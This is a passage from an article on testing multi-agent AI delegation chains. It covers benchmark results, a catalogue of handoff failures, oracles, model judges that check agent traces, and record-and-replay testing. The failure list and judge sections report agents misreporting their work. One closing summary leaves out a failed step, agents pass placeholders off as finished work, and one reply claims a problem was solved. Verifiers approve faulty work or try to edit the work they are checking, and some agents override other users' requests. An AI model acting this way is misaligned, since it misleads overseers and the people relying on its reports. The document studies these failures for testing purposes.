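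An agent's place in the chain also mattered. The knowledge-base agent, which maintains help articles, passed 64.4% of the time when the task began with it. When the task began with another agent, the knowledge-base agent passed between 34.4% and 54.5% of the time, depending on which agent came first. The tasks differed, so position may not explain the whole gap. But in the traces, many of the knowledge-base agent's failures began earlier, with a missing or incomplete handoff. A component test that gave the agent complete instructions would not reproduce those failures.

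### Deciding when to delegate

Agents in EntCollabBench have to delegate because they lack the tools to do everything themselves. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an orchestrator with all the tools chooses whether and how to delegate. It uses 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers or managing online courses, each annotated with an ideal plan that specifies when to start sub-agents, which kinds to use and what each should do. The ideal plan includes delegation in 89 tasks and none in the other 77.

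A *missed* delegation is one of the 89 tasks in which the orchestrator delegates nothing. An *unnecessary* delegation is one of the 77 in which it delegates anyway. Mismatches are harder to count. A language model labels every delegated sub-task by its function, and the software pairs these with the sub-tasks in the plan. If the orchestrator delegates *E* sub-tasks, the plan has *G*, and *m* of them match, the match score is:

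$$F = \frac{2m}{E+G}$$

For example, if the plan has nine sub-tasks and the orchestrator delegates six, five of which match, the score is 10/15, or 67%.

Each model also attempted all the tasks alone. The last column below compares its success rates with and without access to sub-agents.

| Model | Missed | Unnecessary | Match score | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −21.7 |
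| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −4.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | +10.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +4.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | +3.6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated almost everything and performed much worse as a result. But following the ideal plan more closely didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 missed half of the recommended delegations and still tied for the largest gain. The multi-agent setup improved Kimi K3's success, speed or cost on 130 tasks, but the model had not delegated at all on 89 of them.

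Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the ideal plan, with instructions to follow it. Its match score rose to 92.5%, but on the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as it did when working alone. It took fewer steps and cost more. A "missed" delegation is therefore better read as a case where the annotators thought delegating would save time than as an error.

I don't have much confidence in the models' ranking, because the harness came from Kimi's developer and the models ran at different reasoning settings, from medium for GPT-5.6-Sol to maximum for Kimi K3.

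### Keeping roles apart

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) splits software and data tasks among three agents. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit anything. The Executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the work. Separate containers enforce these limits, so an agent cannot take over another's job. A script checks the finished work, and a run must meet every check to pass, except a final one on the Verifier's paperwork.

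The benchmark has 851 task templates. Kim and colleagues tested 13 models on a sample of 90 tasks, both as teams and as single agents with full access. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than alone, while Gemma 4 31B scored 5.6 points lower.

Task difficulty explains part of this variation. In a separate experiment with Gemini-3 Flash on 155 tasks, the team beat the single agent by 15.7 points on the 20% of tasks where the single agent scored lowest. The team trailed by 7 to 10 points on the 60% of tasks where the single agent scored highest.

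Some of the requirements' content was lost at both handoffs. The Planner's messages contained 79% of the key terms from the requirements on average, but the Executor's tool inputs and outputs contained only 24%. The Executor may have followed some requirements without repeating their wording, so 24% is a lower bound.

At the other handoff, Verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the script's checks. Counting the many runs that had no verdict lowers the figure to 22.3%. Some Verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim to have finished. These Verifiers ran on small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini), so a stronger model might do better. In the 155-task experiment, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points.

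### Many agents compared with one coordinator

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests a looser kind of group, in which each agent serves a different person and the agents have to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compares this team with a single coordinating agent that receives everyone's requests. The study covers 77 scenarios and up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and scores the outcomes from logs.

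The agents don't pass a task down a chain, so the results apply to delegation only in part. They do help to show what a group loses when no agent has the whole picture:

| Scenario and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
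| Clinic with facts spread over several calls, successful bookings | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In the remaining scenarios, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team did. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the team's agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request reached that agent's context before the agent committed to the order in only 47% to 67% of runs.

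Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Opus 5 cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, and 73.1% succeeded. A plain rerun, with no fix, succeeded in 45.5% of cases, which is the baseline for judging the effect of blocking checkout.

In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 missed an urgent patient whose facts came in over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all those facts, so better message delivery would not have solved the clinic's problem. Many agents offered the urgent patient a later appointment when they should have moved a routine one. With firmer instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

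### A list of delegation failures

The error analyses behind these scores are more useful to a tester than the scores themselves. The list below draws on those analyses and two narrower studies. Cases come from EntCollabBench unless another source is named.

- **No handoff.** An agent running on Qwen3.5-122B sent an email and scheduled a meeting correctly, then tried to update a help article itself. Only the knowledge-base agent had the necessary tools, so the update never happened.
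- **Missing information.** In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build other agents, an orchestrator gives coding work to a sub-agent that knows only what the orchestrator writes. It sometimes leaves out the exact field names that the finished program must use. Its instructions tell it to include relevant context, but not to copy the interface word for word.
- **A handoff made too early.** A developer agent asked a testing agent to edit a file on a code branch that didn't exist yet. It later created the branch but never repeated the request.
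- **A placeholder passed on as real work.** A developer agent was supposed to copy database code from a shared drive. It created the file with only a placeholder comment inside, and the work moved on.
- **A question that ends the task.** The knowledge-base agent asked for the missing text of an article. The agent that had delegated the work stopped instead of supplying it.
- **Agents at cross purposes.** A developer agent wrote a testing checklist itself and then asked the testing agent to create the same file. The second agent failed because the file already existed. In *Worse Together*, agents overrode part of another user's special request in 65% to 77% of group-booking runs, depending on the model.
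- **An unreported failure.** GPT-5.4 used the wrong calendar name, received an error and carried on. Its closing summary mentioned the email and the article but not the missing meeting.
- **A bad result accepted.** In MS-Eval, a GPT-5.6-Sol sub-agent returned a summary with details missing, and other sub-agents built a spreadsheet and emails from it without checking. The task failed after 41 steps. The same model working alone had solved it in 21.
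- **A result rejected without checking.** *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, quotes an orchestrator that overruled its sub-agent about a novel's publication year from memory. Its instructions described the sub-agent as a specialist in factual questions.
- **Unnecessary delegation.** In MS-Eval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sensibly gave five research topics to five sub-agents, then gave the report to a sixth, which took 70 steps. The model needed only 51 for the entire task when it worked alone.

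Most of these cases come without counts, so the failures can't be ranked by frequency. Some have no easy fix. *Lost in Delegation* also describes sub-agents that could not open a web page and didn't tell the orchestrator. Instructing them to report such failures brought only limited gains.

### Comparison with an earlier taxonomy

The best-known taxonomy of multi-agent failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). It sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the work. Cemri and colleagues built it from a close reading of 150 traces, and their annotators agreed well on how to apply it (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

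About half of the list above fits MAST well. A handoff with missing information is MAST's "information withholding", an unanswered question is "ignored other agent's input", and a Verifier that approves faulty work is "incorrect verification". The placeholder is partly a failure to ask for clarification. An agent that does another agent's job arguably violates its role, which MAST counts under system design. A handoff made too early or for no good reason has no close match in MAST, which describes what goes wrong in a conversation between agents. MS-Eval also covers whether the conversation should have taken place.

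MAST also omits many types of failure outside coordination. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares it with a list of 65 failure types drawn from published research and GitHub projects. Of the failures found on GitHub, 63% belonged to types with no MAST counterpart, although MAST made finer distinctions about coordination. A team could use MAST to plan its handoff tests but would need another failure list to plan tests for the rest of the system.

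Some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found in models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 now seem to be mainly a problem for weaker models. The Qwen-3 models in TeamBench scored at most 5.6%, largely because they made invalid tool calls or ran out of context. The stronger models usually got past that stage and failed later, for example by using a valid tool with the wrong value.

Weak checking has been a more persistent problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that consult stronger models, applies MAST to failed runs and finds that ignored input and incorrect verification are the most common failures. The mix of failures depends heavily on the system, though. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations and reports a prevalence of only 1.9% for ignored input, compared with 11.8% for disobeying the task specification.

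*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents also tended to contact a colleague only if the task said what that colleague had. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had the file. These agents represented different people or organisations, but an orchestrator could make the same mistake with its own workers.

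Newer models may also gain less from working in groups. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reports that the advantage of groups over single agents shrank as models improved. TeamBench fits that pattern, since its teams helped most where a single agent struggled. MS-Eval fits it less well, because Kimi K3 and Qwen-3.8-Max both gained 10.2 points. The studies use different tasks and harnesses, so we can't compare them to determine how much rarer any particular failure has become.

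### What a benchmark can do as a regression suite

Suppose the refund service's team wants to move its policy agent to a new model. A benchmark offers more than most teams could build themselves. It comes with tasks and their correct end states, and the team can compare its results with published scores. EntCollabBench restores its databases before every task, so both models would start from the same records. TeamBench can generate new versions of a task with different details, which makes memorised answers less useful. It also runs the same tasks without a Planner or a Verifier, which helps show whether each role is worth having.

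But if the team rewrites the intake agent's prompt instead, its EntCollabBench score can't change, because EntCollabBench doesn't use that prompt. It doesn't use the shop's refund rules or payment tool either. A benchmark can detect a regression only in a part it shares with the deployed system, usually the model, so it is the wrong test for most of a team's routine changes.

Even when the change being tested is a new model, good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Safety benchmarks are designed to test different risks, so delegation benchmarks might agree more closely. Still, a shop's refund chain probably differs from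 EntCollabBench at least as much as two benchmarks differ from each other.

An average score can also hold steady or rise while results on some tasks get worse. Adding sub-agents left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate in MS-Eval unchanged, but it gained 11 tasks and lost 11 others, a regression for anyone who depended on one of the lost tasks. In EntCollabBench, Qwen3.5-122B scored higher overall than the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, 33.3% to 31.0%, but completed only 6 of the 40 multi-stage record-changing tasks, while the smaller model completed 9. Chance could explain that three-task gap and some of DeepSeek's 22 reversals. When Kim and colleagues tried different combinations of models in TeamBench, 28.9% of the individual results flipped between random seeds.

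A team's pass rate can stay the same even when its agents don't keep to their roles. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles were enforced by containers with teams whose roles were only described in prompts. Pass rates didn't differ significantly, but Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the enforced ones. A Verifier that rewrites the work is a serious problem for a company that relies on an independent check before release.

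Benchmarks seldom report which of the possible handoffs between agents their runs used. EntCollabBench has 11 agents, which allows up to 110 handoffs if each direction is counted separately. Yu and colleagues report pass rates for each agent rather than each handoff, so a team can't tell from a high score which handoffs worked. The code and data are public, so someone could count the handoffs from the traces. This is less of a problem for TeamBench because its three roles are fixed and every full-team run is meant to follow the same route.

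Cost limits how often a team can run these suites. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. That expense might be reasonable before a major change of model, but it is hard to justify after every prompt edit.

Few teams seem to rely on public benchmarks. *MAESTRO* (2026), a testing suite for agent groups, cites a survey in which nearly 75% of teams with multi-agent systems in production used no benchmark and the rest built their own. Building one's own seems right for regression testing, and the failures above are a good source of test cases. For example, the refund team could remove the order number from the intake agent's summary. Handoffs in that service only run forward, so the policy agent can't ask the intake agent for the number. The test would show whether the policy agent asks the customer,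 stops, or makes up an order number and passes it to the payments agent.

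## Judging whether a chain behaved correctly

After a test run, a team needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the chain behaved correctly. Testers call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the *oracle problem*. The problem is harder for delegation chains because a run can produce the right result even when an earlier step went wrong.

A chain can also reach a good result by many routes. In the refund service, the policy agent might read the refund rules before or after it checks when the kettle arrived, and either order is fine. A bad route is harder to spot when the result looks right. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an airline agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database looks the same as it would if Bob had asked for the bag.

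### Four oracles for the refund service

Suppose the broken kettle cost 40 and the customer has asked the shop to wait for a new bank card. The team could judge the run in four ways:

| Oracle | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of the shop's records | The payments agent refunds 4,000 | The policy agent never reads the refund rules, but the kettle happens to qualify |
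| Required steps in a required order | The policy agent never reads the refund rules | The policy agent reads the rules for the wrong product |
| Conditions checked at each handoff | The intake agent's summary leaves out the bank card | The payments agent receives the condition and pays at once anyway |
| A language model that reads the trace | The policy agent reduces the condition to a remark that the customer has had card trouble | The confirmation promises a free replacement that nobody ordered |

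The entries for the model judge are only likely outcomes, since its verdicts vary. The other three can be ordinary code.

What a final-state check can detect depends on when the test ends. If the test ends before the customer confirms the new card, a refund paid too early is visible because the records should not contain one yet. If the simulated customer confirms the card before the test ends, the records may look the same as after a correct run.

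The step check in the table compares only the tools the agents called. If it also compared the arguments, such as the product code, it would catch the lookup of the wrong rules.

Handoff checks show where a fault began. They are stronger in a test than in live use, because the team wrote the customer's message and knows what the "when to pay" field should contain. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) gives a format for such requirements, in which code compares named settings with whole numbers and can join these comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The customer's condition would be written as "pay = 1 implies card_confirmed = 1".

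*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes more fields for each handoff. The message separates verified facts from guesses and names the agent that may decide on any change to the records. It also lists the actions the next agent may take. The harness determines this list so the sending agent can't extend it.

Experimental evidence supports checking the handoff itself. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that an agent had correctly identified a condition that had to be met before anyone acted. They then varied only the handoff to the next agent. Handoffs that stated the condition directly always preserved it, but summaries and plans repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the next agent could set aside. Some of those runs could still end well, so a final-state check would not reliably show that the condition had been weakened.

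All of these checks except the first depend on what the trace contains. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that checking a rule can have three results: followed, broken or undecidable. If the trace records the payment but not the customer's confirmation, nobody can tell whether the payments agent waited. A test suite should report such runs separately, because counting them as passes would hide the fact that evidence is missing.

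### What AgenTest measured

Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Testing Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories in CI* (2026) correctly repeats AgenTest's figure of about 60% for hidden faults. Its description of that figure, as the share of "multi-turn agent logic bugs" that leave a completely clean final database, is not quite right.

Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Each is a single agent with tools, so the tests involved no handoffs between agents.

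One testing tool collects business rules from the agent's prompt and tool descriptions, and has a language model infer rules that neither states. It splits these into 551 cases, each with a situation, a request and the behaviour required. For example, if a customer booked within the last 24 hours and asks to cancel, the agent may cancel the booking. To test a case, the tool sets up a matching database and a simulated customer, runs the conversation, and checks the messages, tool calls and changes to the data. It could build tests for 504 of the cases and ran each three times per model, varying the customer's behaviour after the first run.

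A run counted as faulty only if it broke the rule under test and two of the researchers confirmed this from the trace. All runs that broke the same rule in the same situation counted as one bug. This gave 89 bugs for DeepSeek and 121 for Qwen.

The 60% is a share of faulty *runs*, not of bugs:

| Faulty runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Left the database unchanged | 42% | 37% |
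| Changed it in a way that a correct run could also have done | 18% | 22% |
| Total that the final state cannot reveal | 60% | 59% |

"Clean" is therefore misleading for the middle row, which includes cases like Bob's, where the agent charged the wrong person's card.

The figure also doesn't describe everyday failures. With an ordinary, cooperative customer, Quan and colleagues found only 6 bugs on DeepSeek in 504 runs. Most of the rest appeared when the simulated customer did something awkward, such as agreeing to a change before the agent had listed the details. In about half of DeepSeek's bugs, the agent broke rules that nobody had written down for it. Reviewers also judged that 12% of the 551 cases were themselves incorrect, though the manual check should have kept those out of the bug count.

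AgenTest tests only one rule at a time, which is a gap when testing delegation chains. The bugs that only its competitors found mostly arose in long tasks with several goals. Still, its test cases depend only on the prompt and the tools, so a team can reuse them unchanged when it switches models.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring steps

Other studies look for violations among runs that pass an outcome check. In *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models handled 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of the 840 runs, 582 achieved the right outcome, but 466 of those (80%) broke the required process, for example by skipping a required notice. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, depending on the model and type of task.

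Such figures depend heavily on which rules are counted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench score. One of the rules forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. The agent broke it in 128 of 140 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces, though few customers would mind. Quan and colleagues left this rule out of their bug counts because the agents broke it so often, whatever the test was about.

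CXBench shows the same sensitivity. Normally its software submits a form once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. After the researchers removed the checks that concerned only the method of submission, the share was 18.3%, so most of the drop came from the scoring.

The opposite approach, matching every step against a reference run, rejects too many runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and wrote a rule that required a fixed sequence of tools. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and it passed every scripted correct run. But when a language model acted as the agent, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that passed the other checks. Some of those 27 may have been faulty, since the other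 checks could not detect every kind of fault, but a team would still have to read them all.

This is a serious drawback for regression testing, because a better policy agent might get the information it needs in one lookup instead of two, and a test that requires a strict match with the baseline would report that as a failure.

Outcome checks can also reject valid runs. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out valid ways to handle the request, so an agent could behave properly and still fail.

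A sensible compromise, which Daily AI in Testing Briefing also recommends, is to require a few steps in order and allow anything in between. The refund team could require the chain to check the rules, then get any confirmation the customer asked for, and then make the payment, all for the same order. A step should be required if the shop would object to its absence even when the refund turned out right. Reading the rules qualifies, but looking up the order exactly once does not.

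The team should also keep the outcome and process scores separate. In CXBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%. A team that scored only outcomes would miss that drop when moving from GLM to DeepSeek.

### How reliable model judges are

Code can't check everything that agents write, so many teams ask a language model to read the trace. The share of faulty runs that the judge flags says little by itself, because a judge that flags everything would score 100%. Mohammadi therefore made faulty copies of correct runs, with one planted fault in each, and compared the judge's verdicts on both:

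$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty copies flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0.

A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its Δ was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

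That judge was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught an offer of a voucher all 8 times, but the other three promises only once in 42 attempts. One reply contained a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace, and the judge approved the run after going through all six steps.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same design with agents that work in simulated patient records. Six open-weight models judged 416 faulty runs with the full trace in view. A rule-based checker and the benchmark's own grader, which uses reference answers, examined the same runs. The figures are the percentages of faulty runs that each detected:

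| Planted fault | Model judges (average) | Rule-based checker | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 99 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Order that contradicts a laboratory result | 78 | 100 | 100 |
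| Action reported but never carried out | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Value misreported | 49 | 70 | 100 |

These results contradict another claim in the Daily AI in Testing Briefing, that model judges suffer from "argument blindness" and can't reliably spot a swapped identifier. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses that term for a possible weakness but reports no measurements of it. Ghafouri's judges nearly always noticed the wrong patient but had more trouble comparing an agent's statement with the data. In a review of 40 runs that judges had wrongly passed, the judges acknowledged the contradiction in nine of their explanations but still called the run safe.

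The judges needed to see what the tools returned. They flagged 56% of correct runs when they saw only the final answer, about 40% when they saw the tool calls but not the results, and 6% when they saw the full trace. Adding the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it made misreported values harder to detect.

When faults are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Combining methods reduces the number of missed faults. Together, the rule-based checker and a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the planted faults, because the judges detected wrong units and codes that the checker's rules didn't adequately cover.

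Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. When a language model worked at Mohammadi's refund desk, the other checks found faults in 13 of 60 runs, but the step-by-step judge caught only 6 of those. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and replied as though it had solved the problem. The judge was a small model, and a larger one would probably do better.

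CXBench used a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, and an expert reviewed 120 of its verdicts. The expert agreed with 95% of the fail verdicts but only 70% of the pass verdicts. The researchers had also used these runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower. CXBench's headline result depends heavily on the judge, whose verdict is the only basis for 329 of the 466 hidden violations.

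None of these studies tests judges on long delegation chains. The nearest evidence is *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares model judges with people on 200 traces from coding agents. The judges and people agreed well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read a file it should not have. The judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. A team would therefore probably get better results by asking a judge about one handoff at a time than about whether the whole chain behaved well.

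### When the oracle changes or breaks

A judge's behaviour can also change. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and instructions on a newer version of its serving software, the number of correct runs it flagged fell from 33 to 23 in 100. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that rated a trace safe under one wording of a policy and unsafe under another with the same meaning. The refund team should use the same judge to score the baseline and the new version. Otherwise, it could mistake a change in the judge for a regression.

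Oracles written in ordinary code also have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose oracle worked out the correct final state by replaying a reference solution in the agent's environment, but never undid the changes the replay made. If the harness scored a run after the session had ended, the oracle compared the reference solution's state with itself instead of with the agent's.

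The paper proposes tests that any such oracle should pass. Calling the oracle must not change the records it grades, calling it twice must give the same verdict, and the order in which it scores the runs must not affect the results. The refund team could add a simpler test by giving its oracle a trace with a known fault, such as a payment before the customer's confirmation, and checking that the oracle marks the run as failed.

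### Comparing runs when nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes a team can't say what the correct result is, but it does know how two results should compare. A program that finds the shortest route between two towns is a simple example. Few people could check the route by hand, but if every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination should not change its length. A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) follows the definition by Chen and colleagues, in which a relation covers at least two inputs and their outputs. For two inputs, it has this form:

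$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1,x_2)\ \Rightarrow\ R_{\text{out}}\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)$$

If the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another.

In one test, a customer asks the refund service for money back on a kettle and a toaster from separate orders. In a second test, the customer names the toaster first. The two subtasks are independent, so each item should receive the same refund in both tests. A difference would suggest that one item's details had affected the other's refund, or that an agent had skipped the item named last. The team can make this comparison without working out the correct refunds, but it needs several runs of each test because agents' behavior varies by chance.

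The relation holds only if the subtasks are independent. Suppose the shop capped a customer's refunds at 50 a month, and the customer returned a 40 kettle and a 30 toaster. Processing the kettle first would refund 40 for the kettle and 10 for the toaster, while processing the toaster first would refund 20 for the kettle and 30 for the toaster. The total would be the same, so the team should compare totals in that case.

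*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this idea to agents by comparing the final state and ignoring differences in wording or route. The tests reword a request, reorder its constraints, or add irrelevant details and corrections. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the more heavily altered ones. The experiment has only 20 tasks, and the right answer to each was already known, so the results are better evidence of agents' sensitivity to such changes than of how well the relations work as an oracle.

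A relation can't detect a fault that affects both runs equally. If the refund service always ignores conditions on payment, swapping the kettle and the toaster will never reveal it. To catch it, the team needs a relation in which the result should change. For example, the team could send the same request with and without the sentence about the new bank card. The amount should stay the same, but when the sentence is included, no money should move until the customer confirms the card.

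## Recording runs and replaying them with one part changed

An oracle can detect that the refund team's chain failed, but not whether the team's latest edit caused the failure. Rerunning the chain doesn't show this either, because every agent writes new text on every run. Suppose the payments agent pays too early, so the team rewrites the policy agent's prompt and sends the same customer message again. This time the payments agent waits for the new bank card. The new prompt may have fixed the fault, or the intake agent may have written a better summary.

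Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much reruns vary when nothing changes in *Repair or Resample?*. They repeated 54 successful runs from three multi-agent frameworks three times each, with the same settings and random sampling turned off. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed repeat. A full rerun of a failed task reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time.

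A rerun can also pass for a bad reason. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents never found the weather records. In one rerun they answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted, although they said in the answer that they had relied on general historical patterns.

A team can avoid much of this by recording a run and holding part of it fixed while it changes something else.

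### Stubbed models and layered tests

Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, build such tests in three steps:

1. **Record.** The harness saves a trace of each turn.
2. **Stub.** A substitute with the same interface as the model returns prepared replies, so the rest of the harness runs unchanged.
3. **Assert.** Ordinary code checks the new trace for the expected steps.

One of their tests covers an agent that helps drivers. The test uses prepared replies for the first part of the conversation, a vehicle diagnosis that finds nothing wrong. It then switches to the real model, and the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one for the right reason. The checks don't depend on wording, so a team can keep them when it translates the driver's messages.

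In Kohl and colleagues' version of the test pyramid, a whole agent in a group counts as a component, so tests of handoffs belong in the middle layer:

| Layer | Example from the refund service | Live models |
|---|---|---|
| Components (many tests) | The payment tool rejects a refund above the price of the order | Usually none |
| Interactions (fewer) | Given a prepared decision to wait, the payments agent doesn't call the payment tool | None, or only the agent under test |
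| Whole system (fewest) | The broken-kettle request runs from the customer's message to the confirmation | All |

The next layer runs only if every test in the layer below passes, so a change that breaks something simple never reaches the expensive tests. Kohl and colleagues report easier debugging and cheaper tests, but they did not compare teams that used the method with teams that didn't.

They also warn that an integration test in which every interacting part is a stub reveals little about integration. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) also points out that tests built on stubs guarantee success only if the stubs match the real software, and finds that coding agents add stubs to tests more often than other contributors do. Block's *testing pyramid for ai agents* partly addresses this by running the real tool servers once, recording everything they send and receive,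 and playing that back in later tests. The stub is then accurate when recorded, but the tool may change afterwards.

### Cut-point replay

Once a failure has happened in real use, a team can turn its recording into a regression test. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul do this with *cut-point replay*, which runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the record:

1. Developers mark the *boundaries*, meaning every point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route.
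2. During the original run, the software saves the input and output each time the agent crosses a boundary. It numbers the crossings, so the second model call becomes agent[2].
3. Developers choose which crossings to run live with the new code. The others return their recorded outputs.
4. An assertion checks the result, for example that a new safeguard blocked the payment.

The replay stops with an error if the new code crosses a stubbed boundary more or fewer times than the old code did. This check doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same.

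Chawla and Koul tested the method on six recorded failures. In one, a tool mistook a dollar amount for a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell about $1,000. In another, the size of a refund came from the order number. The other four were an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file.

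Each test replayed the first model call from the record, then ran the tool and the next model call live. All six tests failed on the faulty tool, passed on the corrected one and passed after harmless edits. When Chawla and Koul stubbed every boundary, the same assertions failed on all three versions. The tool never ran, so the tests received the recorded unsafe result even when the code had been fixed.

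They also replayed the recordings in full 20 times and found no differences. This is weak evidence about real agents, because fixed code stood in for the models and would have given the same replies anyway.

A more informative mutation study planted 192 faults in the corrected tools. The cut-point tests caught 51 and the fully stubbed tests caught none. Of the 141 missed faults, 110 were undetectable by any test built from these recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision. The other 31 changed details that the assertions didn't check, such as a status label. None of the missed faults allowed the recorded unsafe action.

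Each recording therefore tests one input. If the refund team caps refunds at 100 and someone later raises the cap to 1,000, a recording of a 4,000 refund will still pass. All six recordings also come from small agents with three steps and no handoffs.

### Continuing one history in three ways

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, uses replay to find out what a single rule contributes to a group's result. In Han's test groups, three agents supply reports, an aggregator combines them and a submitter acts on the decision. Han ran each group up to the step where a rule applied, froze the history at that point and continued it in three ways:

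- with the rule intact
- with the rule broken
- with the rule broken and then restored

All three continuations start from identical text, so the earlier agents' wording can't explain a difference between them. The restored version shows whether the damage disappears when the fault is removed. Model calls after the freeze can still vary by chance.

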